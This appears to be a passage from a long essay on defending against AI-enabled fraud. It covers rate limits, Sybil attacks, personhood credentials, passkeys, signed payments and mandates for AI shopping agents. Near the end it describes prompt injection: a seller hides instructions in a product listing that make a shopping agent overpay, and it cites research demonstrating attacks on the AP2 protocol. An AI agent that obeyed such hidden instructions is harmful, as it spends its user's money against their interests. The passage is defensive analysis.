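AI could raise all three. *Eyes on the Prize*, a newsletter from the fraud-prevention company ThreatMark, describes a seven-day simulation of a pig-butchering scam at Northeastern University. A chatbot persuaded nearly half of the participants to take a risky action, compared with about 18% for human fraudsters. If those rates held in real life, humans would deceive about 180 of every 1,000 targets and the chatbot nearly 500. If software also let the gang contact ten times as many people, it would have nearly 5,000 victims. Taking a risky action in a simulation isn't the same as handing over one's savings, so the real difference could be smaller.

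Seals also reports an Interpol finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional fraud. Some of that difference may be because better-organised gangs adopt AI first.

Defenders should therefore prepare for more attacks and more persuasive ones. They can do this without knowing which attacks used AI. A bank that expects ten times as many scams needs payment checks that still work at that volume, and some existing checks may not.

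### Restricting access to AI

The premises count against using AI detection to decide what to stop, but they don't show that defences should wait until someone acts. Governments and AI companies could also try to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. This isn't actor-neutral, since it targets AI specifically. But it doesn't require anyone to recognise AI output later, because a company that withholds a model already knows the model is an AI.

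Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell set out the options as a "Misuse Chain". Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, divide it into three stages, each with its own kind of intervention:

- *Capabilities interventions* make it harder for malicious people to get the means of causing harm. For example, a company can block its image generator from making sexual images.
- *Harm mitigation* limits the damage when someone misuses a capability. A social network can identify pornographic deepfakes and stop people from sharing them.
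- *Harm response* punishes offenders and compensates victims afterwards.

Most actor-neutral safeguards belong to the two later stages. Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene at those stages when that works, because early interventions tend to block more legitimate use. They think restricting capabilities is most justified when some or all of these conditions hold: the harm is especially large, other measures don't work well enough alone, and the restriction can leave most legitimate users unaffected. Phishing emails are a poor candidate for restriction because email filters and payment checks already exist, and a model that refused to write anything usable for phishing would have to refuse to write emails. The case is much stronger for restricting a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

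Narayanan and Kapoor argue for putting defences where attackers use AI output because a model lacks the context to tell a harmful request from an innocent one, in phishing and more generally. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, objects that some safety measures do belong in the model and that blanket statements either way don't help. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and say that training models to refuse isn't useless. They also acknowledge that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society.

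Rescorla's case for concentrating on downstream effects is more practical. Anyone can download an open model and, with current models, remove its safety training with little loss of ability. The developer can't withdraw a model once it has been downloaded. Restrictions on other models can at most force a well-funded attacker to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results. Rescorla applies this argument even to chemical and biological weapons, where he expects defence to depend largely on physical measures such as restricting the ingredients and detecting suspicious orders to laboratories. Those measures work the same way whether the buyer learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

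In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner disputes the argument for long-term restriction, and takes a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang as its clearest statement. The argument is that AI is advancing quickly in coding and science, and could at some point make massively harmful attacks much easier. Some people will attempt them, society can't reliably prevent them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. On this view, the only way to manage the risk is to stop access to such models from spreading.

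Toner accepts the premises but not the conclusion. The first system to reach a given level of ability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls dramatically. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Restrictions on AI would similarly become more invasive and less effective over time.

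Toner instead proposes treating the delay between the first dangerous system and widespread access as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to strengthen defences. She supports restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the most advanced models private for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add that a society that relies on restriction alone has a single point of failure. One breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undermine the restrictions, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

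### Harms too large or too fast to absorb

The case for restricting access to AI is strongest for disasters that nobody can reverse. Safeguards that stopped 99% of fraud would work very well, because the remaining losses would be small and banks could refund them. Suppose that physical and medical safeguards also stop 99% of attempts to cause a pandemic by releasing a pathogen. If 100 groups each make one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If restrictions on AI reduced the number of attempts to ten, the chance would fall to about 10%. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the ten remaining groups aren't the most capable ones, which they might well be. Even so, restricting access can be very valuable when later defences are good but not perfect.

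The other difficulty is speed. Rescorla expects that in many cases attackers will find and use flaws before defenders can install fixes. He reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and that researchers have shown similar capabilities in open models. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor cited their own analysis, which had found that open models added little cybersecurity risk by automating the search for vulnerabilities, but that finding now looks out of date.

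Defenders may also be slow for reasons that have little to do with technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad range of defences and call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. But they also argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. If so, hospitals and government agencies will probably be slow to adopt new defences too. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their Knight Institute essay that attackers don't face this delay, because they can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. In the same essay, they concede that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience needs. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if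 several new threats arrived within a few years during other upheavals.

These are good reasons to delay access to the most dangerous capabilities, but they don't answer the objections to AI detection. How much a delay achieves depends on what defenders can do before it ends. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had early access to Mythos and could look for flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. That may be long enough for a browser maker with skilled engineers, but schools, hospitals and power grids, which they count among the systems most at risk, will probably need longer.

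## Do limits on volume still work when effort is cheap?

Restrictions on AI can delay attackers, but ordinary defences must still handle the attacks that follow. Many of those defences work by making abuse slow or tedious. The simplest is a rate limit, which passes the substitution test because it counts messages the same way whether a person or a program sends them. How well it works depends on how easily an attacker can get another account.

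### How a rate limit works

Many online services use a method called a token bucket. Suppose that a messaging service gives each new account a bucket of 20 tokens. Each message uses up one token. The service adds a token every three minutes, but the bucket never holds more than 20. An account with no tokens has to wait for the next one. The most that a new account can send in its first *T* hours is therefore

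20 + 20*T*

That comes to 40 messages in the first hour and 500 in the first day. Someone who invites 15 friends to a party won't notice the limit. A program that can send 1,000 messages a minute will use up its bucket in just over a second, then slow down to one message every three minutes.

But the formula applies to each account separately. In a Sybil attack, someone with 1,000 accounts can send 500,000 messages in a day while keeping each account within the limit. A rate limit also does little when the attacker needs only one success, as with the caller who wants £240,000 from the accounts department.

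### Why one person can have many identities

John Douceur of Microsoft Research explained in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why it is so hard to stop one attacker from posing as many users. In a network where computers know nothing about each other and no trusted authority vouches for them, two strangers can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. The test also has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can hold ρ identities. If a cheap phone has to be able to pass, a server with 500 times the computing power can pose as 500 phones.

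This assumes that everyone takes the test at the same moment. If they don't, the attacker can pass once, then reuse the same resources to pass again, without limit. Websites almost always admit people one at a time, so a program that takes ten seconds to get past a CAPTCHA can open 8,640 accounts a day. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If every newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, an attacker with three accounts can let in as many more as they like.

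Douceur's solution is a trusted authority that gives each participant exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that he offers no method of ensuring this. In practice, someone has to check people manually or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### When an attack pays

Most services don't need to make Sybil attacks impossible. They need to make them unprofitable. An attempt pays if

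*p·v* > *m* + *c*/*n*

where *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *v* is the gain from a success, *m* is the cost of making one attempt, *c* is the price of an account, and *n* is the number of attempts an account can make before the service closes it.

Suppose one scam message in 2,000 succeeds and brings in £1,000, so *p·v* is £0.50. The service takes 90 minutes to notice a scammer's account and close it. Under the rate limit above, the account can send 20 + 20 × 1.5 = 50 messages in that time.

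| Who writes the messages | Cost of one attempt (*m*) | Price of an account (*c*) | Account cost per attempt (*c*/*n*) | Total cost per attempt | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | £2.00 | £0.20 | £0.004 | £2.004 | No |
| An AI | £0.01 | £0.20 | £0.004 | £0.014 | Yes |
| An AI | £0.01 | £30 | £0.60 | £0.61 | No |

In the first row, the scam fails because of the cost of labour. The person would lose money even if the accounts, which cost almost nothing, were free. A service in this position might believe its rate limit was keeping scammers away, and find out otherwise only when AI made the messages cheap to write.

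The AI scam stops being profitable when an account costs 50 × (£0.50 − £0.01), or £24.50. Closing accounts sooner lowers this break-even price, but only helps if replacement accounts cost enough. At £0.20 per account, the scammer makes money even if the service closes each one after a single message, while at £5, closing them after ten messages is enough to make the scam unprofitable.

The rate limit is necessary even when accounts are expensive. Without it, a program that sends 1,000 messages a minute could send 90,000 in the 90 minutes before the service reacts, and a £30 account would add only about £0.0003 to the cost of each message.

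A defender can also reduce *p·v*. If payment checks stopped 99% of the scams that would otherwise succeed, each message would be worth half a penny on average, and a scammer using AI would lose money even if accounts cost only £0.20 each. The formula is less useful for predicting government propaganda, because propagandists may be willing to lose money on every message.

### What accounts cost

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives real prices for one part of *c*. Most platforms check a new account by texting a code to a phone number. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what the sellers charge on more than 500 platforms. These were the average prices of one verification in the year to July 2025:

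| Country | Price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. They think high prices probably reduce abuse, and such prices could plausibly deter someone who earns a few cents from each message. But even at the Japanese price, an account that lasts 50 attempts adds only about ten cents to the cost of each, too little to stop the scam in the example.

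Attackers can also often avoid the expensive countries. Someone can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to post about an American election, and few readers will know where it was registered. This is harder on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the country code of the phone number. A verification cost $1.02 on average for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.10 for X and Instagram. In the month before national elections, the price rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers suspect that influence operations were buying local numbers. When Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

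Platforms can make fake accounts more expensive without checking identity documents. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference arose because platforms can often recognise and block virtual numbers, while numbers from physical SIM cards look like an ordinary customer's. If a buyer has to pay for failures too, a 21% success rate makes each working account almost five times as expensive as it would be if every number worked.

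### Charging in computing time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed raising *m* instead, by requiring a sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each email. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer can't reuse a solution. The technique is now called proof-of-work.

In the version Douceur describes, the computer has to find numbers that a hash function turns into a result ending in a certain number of zeros. It can do this only by trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation.

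If the puzzle takes ten seconds per email, an office worker who sends 50 emails a day won't notice the eight minutes of background computing, but a spammer who sends ten million a day will need about 1,160 computers running day and night.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that spammers can hijack other people's computers to solve the puzzles for free instead of buying their own. Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to stop spam anyway, and found from a large internet provider's records that puzzles that hard would have prevented many legitimate senders from sending their usual volume of email.

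Scams are even harder to stop with proof-of-work because each message is worth more. If a rented processor costs £0.03 an hour, a ten-second puzzle costs less than a hundredth of a penny. To add £0.50 to the cost of a message, the puzzle would have to take almost 17 hours. Cheap AI labour hardly changes this calculation, since proof-of-work never relied on human effort.

### One credential per person

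Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed something closer to Douceur's trusted authority in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). It would work as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials.
2. The person stores the credential on a phone.
3. When they join a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. It also produces a pseudonym that works only on that site.
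4. If the person comes back to open a second account, the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the site can refuse.

Neither the issuer nor the websites can link one person's pseudonyms across sites. A ban would last, because the person couldn't get a new identity the next day.

Adler and colleagues present the credential as a way to show that an account belongs to a real person, but it doesn't show who is using the account, and the holder could let an AI agent run it. The credential limits how many accounts each person can have and leaves each site to decide what to allow on them, so a rate limit based on it would still be actor-neutral.

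The obvious weakness is that people can rent out their credentials. In *Compressed to 0*, Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman studied Idena, a cryptocurrency network that gave one account to each person who passed a short test. Everyone had to take the test at the same time, as Douceur's argument requires. But organisers still gained control of many accounts by paying people to take the test for them. The gangs that run scam compounds could force their captive workers to take such tests for them.

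If people charged £30 to rent out a credential, the scam in the table would no longer make money, but a fraud with an expected gain of £5 an attempt still would. Personhood credentials therefore look more promising against spam and fake reviews than against serious fraud.

Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that issuers could gain a lot of power over who can take part online, and that people who can't get a credential may be shut out. A site could reduce the second risk by giving credential holders higher limits instead of requiring a credential for entry.

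### Effort as a signal

Some institutions have relied on effort to limit volume without ever setting a rule. An employer who asks for a cover letter learns something about applicants from the fact that they took the trouble to write a good one. Economists call this a costly signal. It separates good applicants from bad ones if

cost to a good applicant < benefit of sending it < cost to a bad applicant

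Suppose a convincing letter is worth £10 to a job applicant in improved prospects. A skilled programmer can write one in a few minutes, at a cost of £4 in time. An unskilled one would have to research the task first, at a cost of £15. Only the skilled programmer sends a letter, so the employer can tell the two apart. If a chatbot can write the letter for £0.05, both send one and the employer learns nothing from it. An entry fee wouldn't restore the signal, because the signal depends on the difference between the applicants' costs and a fee raises both equally. Both would still apply with a £5 fee, and neither would with a £12 fee.

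Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this changed on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to the job. Timestamps showed how long most applicants had spent on their applications.

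Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer wrote more tailored applications, and employers valued the tailoring. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved the chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. By 2024, that figure had fallen to about $15. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired applicant would complete the job. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. The number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

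Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without informative applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, partly because ratings and work history were a poor guide to the ability that applications had revealed. The simulation is more extreme than what happened, since employers in 2024 still paid some attention to tailoring. It also covers only one website and one kind of work.

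An AI detector wouldn't bring the old signal back, because good programmers may use chatbots too.

### Five papers each

Scientific conferences have a similar problem, because experts have to read whatever authors submit. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) describes how AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. For its 2027 meeting, the committee limited each author to five papers, made submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video about each one. Authors may use AI but have to disclose substantial use.

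The two previous meetings had each received about 800 papers. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new policies. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The cap may still have reduced the number, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. But a cap per author doesn't limit the total, because 333 people writing alone could submit 1,665 papers without breaking the rule.

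Another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), allows 20 papers per author, a policy it calls a rate limit. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before. A second rule allows each author only one paper on which none of the authors is qualified to review. This rule probably affects many more people, as such papers made up about 20% of submissions in 2026. The organisers recognise that it also gives qualified researchers a reason to sell or give away "gift authorships". A researcher who accepts a stranger as a co-author this way is lending out an identity, much like the people Idena's organisers paid.

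By allowing AI, STOC avoids a rule it probably couldn't enforce. In 2026, another conference, ICML, prohibited some of its reviewers from using language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of those who answered an anonymous survey said they had used one anyway.

The video is a better signal than the paper because it takes less effort for an author who understands the work than for one who doesn't. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes with an author visible on screen, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. An author could still read an AI-written script aloud.

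Live questions are harder to prepare for. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) reports that one of its editors interviewed authors about their ten weak submissions, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own papers. According to its *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), some authors will have to pass an automated interview before their papers go out for review, starting in January 2027.

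*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) tests the system that the journal plans to use, which writes an exam about a paper and scores the author's answers. With 31 researchers, the scores distinguished papers that participants had written from papers they hadn't, with an AUROC of 0.90. Those volunteers had no strong reason to cheat, and the exam relies on supervision to stop people from getting help. The journal can ignore how the paper was written, but it has to keep AI out of the exam, so the exam itself is attribution-dependent. Still, supervising someone for an hour is easier than finding out how they spent the previous six months.

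### What happened to curl's bug bounty

The right limit can change quickly, as it did for curl, a free program for transferring data. In 2019, the project began paying people who found security flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes what followed in a series of blog posts that includes *The pressure* (2026). The scheme uncovered 87 real vulnerabilities. But in 2025, the share of reports that were real fell from over 15% to under 5%, as people submitted convincing reports that a chatbot had made up, so the team had to read more than 20 reports to find one real flaw, instead of six or seven.

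Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to Brockmeier, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work well because a banned user could open a new account the next day.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, which reduced *v* to whatever reputation or satisfaction a reporter might gain. A few days later, Stenberg saw little difference. By the end of February, the number of reports had fallen substantially, but curl had also moved to a different reporting site, so Stenberg couldn't tell which change was responsible. Bounties alone can't explain the earlier flood, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid them and saw no similar increase.

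The project returned to its old site in March, still without rewards. Around then the reports became much better and began arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed a record 12 vulnerabilities. Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on reports, and his wife had become worried about his working hours. A strict cap would have eased the pressure in 2025 with little harm, but in 2026 it would have turned away reports of real flaws, and the people who sent them could have told someone else.

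A refundable fee might sort good reports from bad ones better than a cap does. If a reporter pays £10 and gets it back when the flaw is real, someone who is right 80% of the time loses £2 per report on average, while someone who is right 5% of the time loses £9.50. A flat entry fee would cost careful and careless reporters the same amount. Stenberg rejected charging people for now because international payments and disputes would create more work and even a small fee could put off people with real findings.

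### The scale test

A second test is whether a rule would still limit the harm if the actor were a thousand times faster and cheaper. This shows whether the rule depends on attackers being slow and expensive, which the substitution test can't show.

For the scam in the table, the test reduces the cost of labour per attempt from £2 to £0.002. With £0.20 accounts, each attempt then costs £0.006 and the scam pays, so the defence fails. With £30 accounts and the rate limit in place, each attempt costs £0.602 and the scam still loses money. A limit on accounts passes the test if *c*/*n* alone is greater than *p·v*. Cover letters fail, and so do bans on accounts that are free to replace.

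Limits work better when they are tied to something the attacker can't multiply. If a bank caps transfers from a customer's account at £1,000 a day, a faster scammer can't take more than that, however many accounts the scammer has. The scammer may still reach more customers, so the cap limits each victim's daily loss but not the combined loss.

The test also has to cover the defender's time. Suppose an accounts department receives three suspicious payment requests a day and spends five minutes calling back about each. Checking a thousand times as many would take 250 hours a day. Each call would still give the right answer, but the staff couldn't make most of them. If the company pays by default unless someone objects, the scammer can get money by sending more requests than the staff can check. If it holds every payment until someone has called, the backlog will delay payments to honest suppliers,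 but the scammer won't get the money.

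## How can an action be tied to someone entitled to take it?

Staff can't make a phone call to confirm each of a thousand payment requests a day. But if the finance director digitally signs each payment she approves, a computer can check for her signature in a fraction of a second and reject any request without it. A signed approval is one form of provenance of actions.

Content provenance can't replace a check of the person's authority. Suppose a sales manager records a video telling the accounts department to pay a supplier £240,000. A C2PA record might prove that the video is genuine, but the manager's spending limit is £5,000, so the department should refuse. It needs a signature from someone with a high enough limit, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the order.

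### Passkeys

Digital signatures use a pair of linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't make a new one.

A passkey uses signatures to replace a password. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) is the technical standard for how browsers and websites handle them. When someone registers, their phone, computer or USB security key creates a key pair for that website alone and sends it the public key. Each login then works as follows:

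1. The website sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
2. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the address of the page it is showing.
3. The user approves the login, for example with a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The device signs data that includes the challenge and the page's address.
5. The website checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

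Suppose a criminal builds a convincing copy of a bank's login page at an address one letter away from the real one. A customer who types in a password and a six-digit code will lose both, because the criminal can enter them on the real site before the code expires. If the customer uses a passkey instead, the criminal can still fetch a challenge from the bank and pass it to the fake page, but the customer's browser has no passkey for that address and can't sign the challenge. If a faulty browser signed it anyway, the signed data would contain the wrong address, and the bank would reject it, provided its server checks the address. *Why Phishing Resistance Works* lists this check as essential. Making the copy more convincing doesn't help the criminal, because neither the browser's check nor the server's depends on what the page looks like.

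Passkeys pass the substitution test. They don't prove that a person is present, because the W3C standard allows ordinary software to hold the keys, and an AI agent with access to that software could log in.

According to Cloudflare (2022), 76 employees of the internet infrastructure company received phishing text messages within one minute on 20 July 2022, with a link to an exact replica of its login page. Three of them entered their passwords, but the attacker still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare gives every employee a physical security key tied to the real site's address. HotHardware's *Cloudflare Details How It Thwarted The Same Smishing Attack That Stung Twilio* reports that the attackers did get into the systems of Twilio, another technology company, and that Twilio presumably relied on one-time codes.

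Three stolen passwords at one company are a small sample, and Twilio may have differed from Cloudflare in other ways. But the case shows why training isn't enough. About 4% of the targets fell for the message. If better training had halved that rate, an attack on 76 people would still have had a 78% chance of fooling at least one.

Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, built two attacks that defeat passkeys. One corrupts the device that creates the keys, so that the attacker knows them. The other changes which security certificates the victim's browser trusts, so that it accepts an impostor site as the real one. Both take far more effort than copying a web page, and the researchers conclude that passkeys largely resist phishing as claimed.

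### Signing a payment

A passkey login shows who opened a banking session. It doesn't protect a payment from malicious software that changes the details afterwards. For that, the bank can ask for a signature on the payment itself:

signature = Sign(private key; payee's account, amount, reference number)

Suppose the finance director wants to pay a supplier £24,000. Her phone shows the account and the amount, she approves with her fingerprint, and the phone signs the order. If malicious software on her computer then changes the amount to £240,000 or swaps in another account, the signature no longer matches the order and the bank rejects it. If a criminal submits the same order twice, the bank recognises the reference number and pays only once.

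The screen is the weak point because software that controls it could show her £24,000 while the device signs for £240,000. The bank would then receive a valid signature for the wrong payment. It is therefore safer to approve the payment on a different device from the one used to enter it.

### Confirming through a separate channel

A call back works in a similar way without special technology, and it should cover the same details. If the employee asks only "Did you request a payment to this supplier?", the director may truthfully say yes because the invoice is real, even though a criminal has changed the account number on it. The employee should read out the amount and the account number, and the director should check them against her own records.

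The chance that a criminal can both send a request and confirm it is

P(controls the first channel) × P(controls the second, given control of the first)

Suppose a criminal has a 2% chance of getting into the director's email and a 1% chance of taking over her phone number. If these are independent, the chance of both is 0.02%. But if the company directory lets her change her phone number by logging in with her email account, anyone who breaks into her email can control both channels. The chance then rises to about 2%, and calling her back adds almost no protection. The number has to be stored where someone with access only to her email can't change it.

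### Checking the sender of an email or call

Email and telephone networks have some automatic checks of their own. The first three in this table apply to email and the last to calls.

| Check | How it works | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | A domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its email | The message came from a listed server | The domain may not be the one the reader sees |
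| DKIM | The sending domain signs the message | The domain vouches for the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts | The domain may not be the one the reader sees |
| DMARC | The receiver checks that the visible sender's domain matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | The visible domain approved the message | Who was using the account, and whether the domain is the one the reader expects |
| STIR/SHAKEN | The caller's phone company signs the calling number | At the highest level, the company knows the customer and their right to use the number | Who is speaking, and whether they are honest |

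A criminal who registers a domain one letter away from the company's can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC and pass all three. A message from the director's hacked mailbox passes too. DMARC lets a domain's owner choose what receivers should do with messages that fail, and some owners ask only for reports, so forged messages may still arrive.

STIR/SHAKEN gives calls a lower attestation level when the phone company knows less about the caller, and older telephone equipment can lose the signature. Rescorla says the system provides some defence against callers who fake a known number, but scammers often invent a reason to call from an unfamiliar one, such as "I lost my phone and need money". He describes a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after hearing a deepfake of her daughter claim to be in legal trouble, and a correctly signed number wouldn't have shown her that the voice was fake.

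Rescorla still favours wider use of STIR/SHAKEN, clearer warnings about unauthenticated calls, and technology that identifies callers by name. He doesn't expect a complete solution, since this kind of fraud already worked without AI.

None of these checks shows that the sender is authorized to order a payment. They help block crude forgeries before anyone reads or hears them, and they work the same way on a forged email whether a person or a model wrote it.

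### Giving authority to an AI agent

People increasingly let AI agents shop for them. If a customer just gives the agent a card number, the shop and the bank don't know what the customer agreed to. It is safer for the customer to sign a limited permission that the agent can show to both.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google first released in 2025, works this way. It calls the signed permission a mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The purchase would go roughly like this:

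1. The agent drafts the conditions, including what to buy, the spending limit and an expiry time.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows them to the customer.
3. The customer approves them, which creates a signed "open" mandate. It contains the agent's public key, so nobody can use a stolen copy without the agent's private key.
4. When the tickets go on sale, the shop signs the details of the basket. The agent creates a "closed" mandate for that exact basket and signs it with its own key.
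5. The shop checks the items against the customer's conditions. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment conditions separately.
6. If everything matches, the sale goes ahead and the agent receives signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

Mandates can also limit the payees, the dates, the total budget and how often the agent may buy. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a checker that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, so the agent can't get round a limit by finding a shop with outdated software. A sample mandate covers one pair of gold trainers from one shop and expires after an hour.

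If the customer is present, she approves the final basket herself. In another sample, she is asked to confirm $150 for one "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit". The approval covers the payee, the amount and a hash of the basket, so the agent can't swap the rabbit for something else at the same price.

AP2 payments can carry a signal that an agent was involved, and AP2's designers think agents need tighter limits than people do. But *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bases the decision to accept a mandate on signatures and conditions, and requires ordinary deterministic code to check them, so nobody has to detect the agent. If a person got hold of the agent's private key and used the mandate by hand, the checks would give the same results.

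AP2 is still at an early stage. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the customer is away, and donated the scheme to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkey standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to develop standards for payments by agents. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines what a customer has allowed, while Verifiable Intent turns that into evidence that shops and card issuers can check for themselves.

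Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight high-risk in at least one kind of system, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. An attacker who can manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs doesn't need to forge a signature.

Suppose a customer lets an agent buy any running shoes for up to £100. A dishonest seller hides instructions in a product listing that make the agent pay £99 for a pair worth £20. The purchase meets every condition of the mandate, and every signature is valid. A mandate that named the exact shoes and shop would have prevented this, but the customer would have had to do more of the shopping herself. A broad mandate with a low limit is a reasonable compromise when the customer can afford to lose the whole amount.

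### Identifying agents on the web

Shops also need to tell a familiar agent from an unknown program. Meunier and Major (2026) propose a way to do this in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The September 2026 document is still a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

The agent's operator publishes public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address, and the website fetches the keys to check the signature. The site can then recognise the same agent next time, and allow, limit or block it.

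According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at a given address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Their draft doesn't cover how a customer passes authority to an agent. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another, so a rate limit on each address is open to Sybil attacks.

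A basic signature covers only the name of the website. Anyone who intercepts it can reuse it for a different request to the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. Operators can limit this reuse by also signing the particular page or the contents of the request.

One purpose of the draft is to let websites treat people and automated traffic differently, so a site could use it to attribute requests to AI. But signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request may come from a person or from a program that doesn't want to identify itself. A shop that receives a signed request still needs a mandate, or some other proof of authority, before it takes the customer's money.

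### Where proof of authority fails

Signatures don't stop a customer from approving a fraudulent payment. In a pig-butchering scam, the victim logs in with a real passkey, sees the correct payee and amount, and approves the transfer because they believe the investment is genuine. The bank receives valid evidence that its customer authorised the payment. If the bank called back to check, the same deceived customer would confirm the transfer.

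A stolen phone is less of a problem if the thief can't unlock it. But a thief who watched the owner type the PIN may be able to use the phone's passkeys and approve payments. The owner needs a quick way to tell the bank to stop accepting that device's keys.

Account recovery is often easier to attack than the passkey. People lose phones, so companies need some way to let them back in. Suppose a help desk wrongly resets the account for one in every 200 impostors who call to say they have lost their phone. A gang that makes 20 calls a week will get in about once every ten weeks. Software that makes 2,000 calls a week with cloned voices will get in about ten times a week, and the criminals can then register their own passkeys. The help desk therefore fails the scale test even though the login passes it. A company can reduce the risk by asking for a second registered device or a visit in person,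 though both make recovery harder for honest customers who have lost all their devices.

Insiders already have some of the authority they need. A clerk who may approve payments of up to £5,000 can send £4,900 to a friend's company with a valid signature. The signature will help investigators later, but it won't stop the payment. If the clerk also manages the list of spending limits, she can raise her own limit to £250,000 and sign for payments up to that amount.

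## Which rules limit the damage when a deception succeeds?

The clerk who can raise her own spending limit is an example of a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. They explain that a user called O'Hara who has no access to a file now may still be able to get it by changing who has access, or by changing who may make that change, and so on. The company should therefore let only someone who can't make payments change the spending limits.

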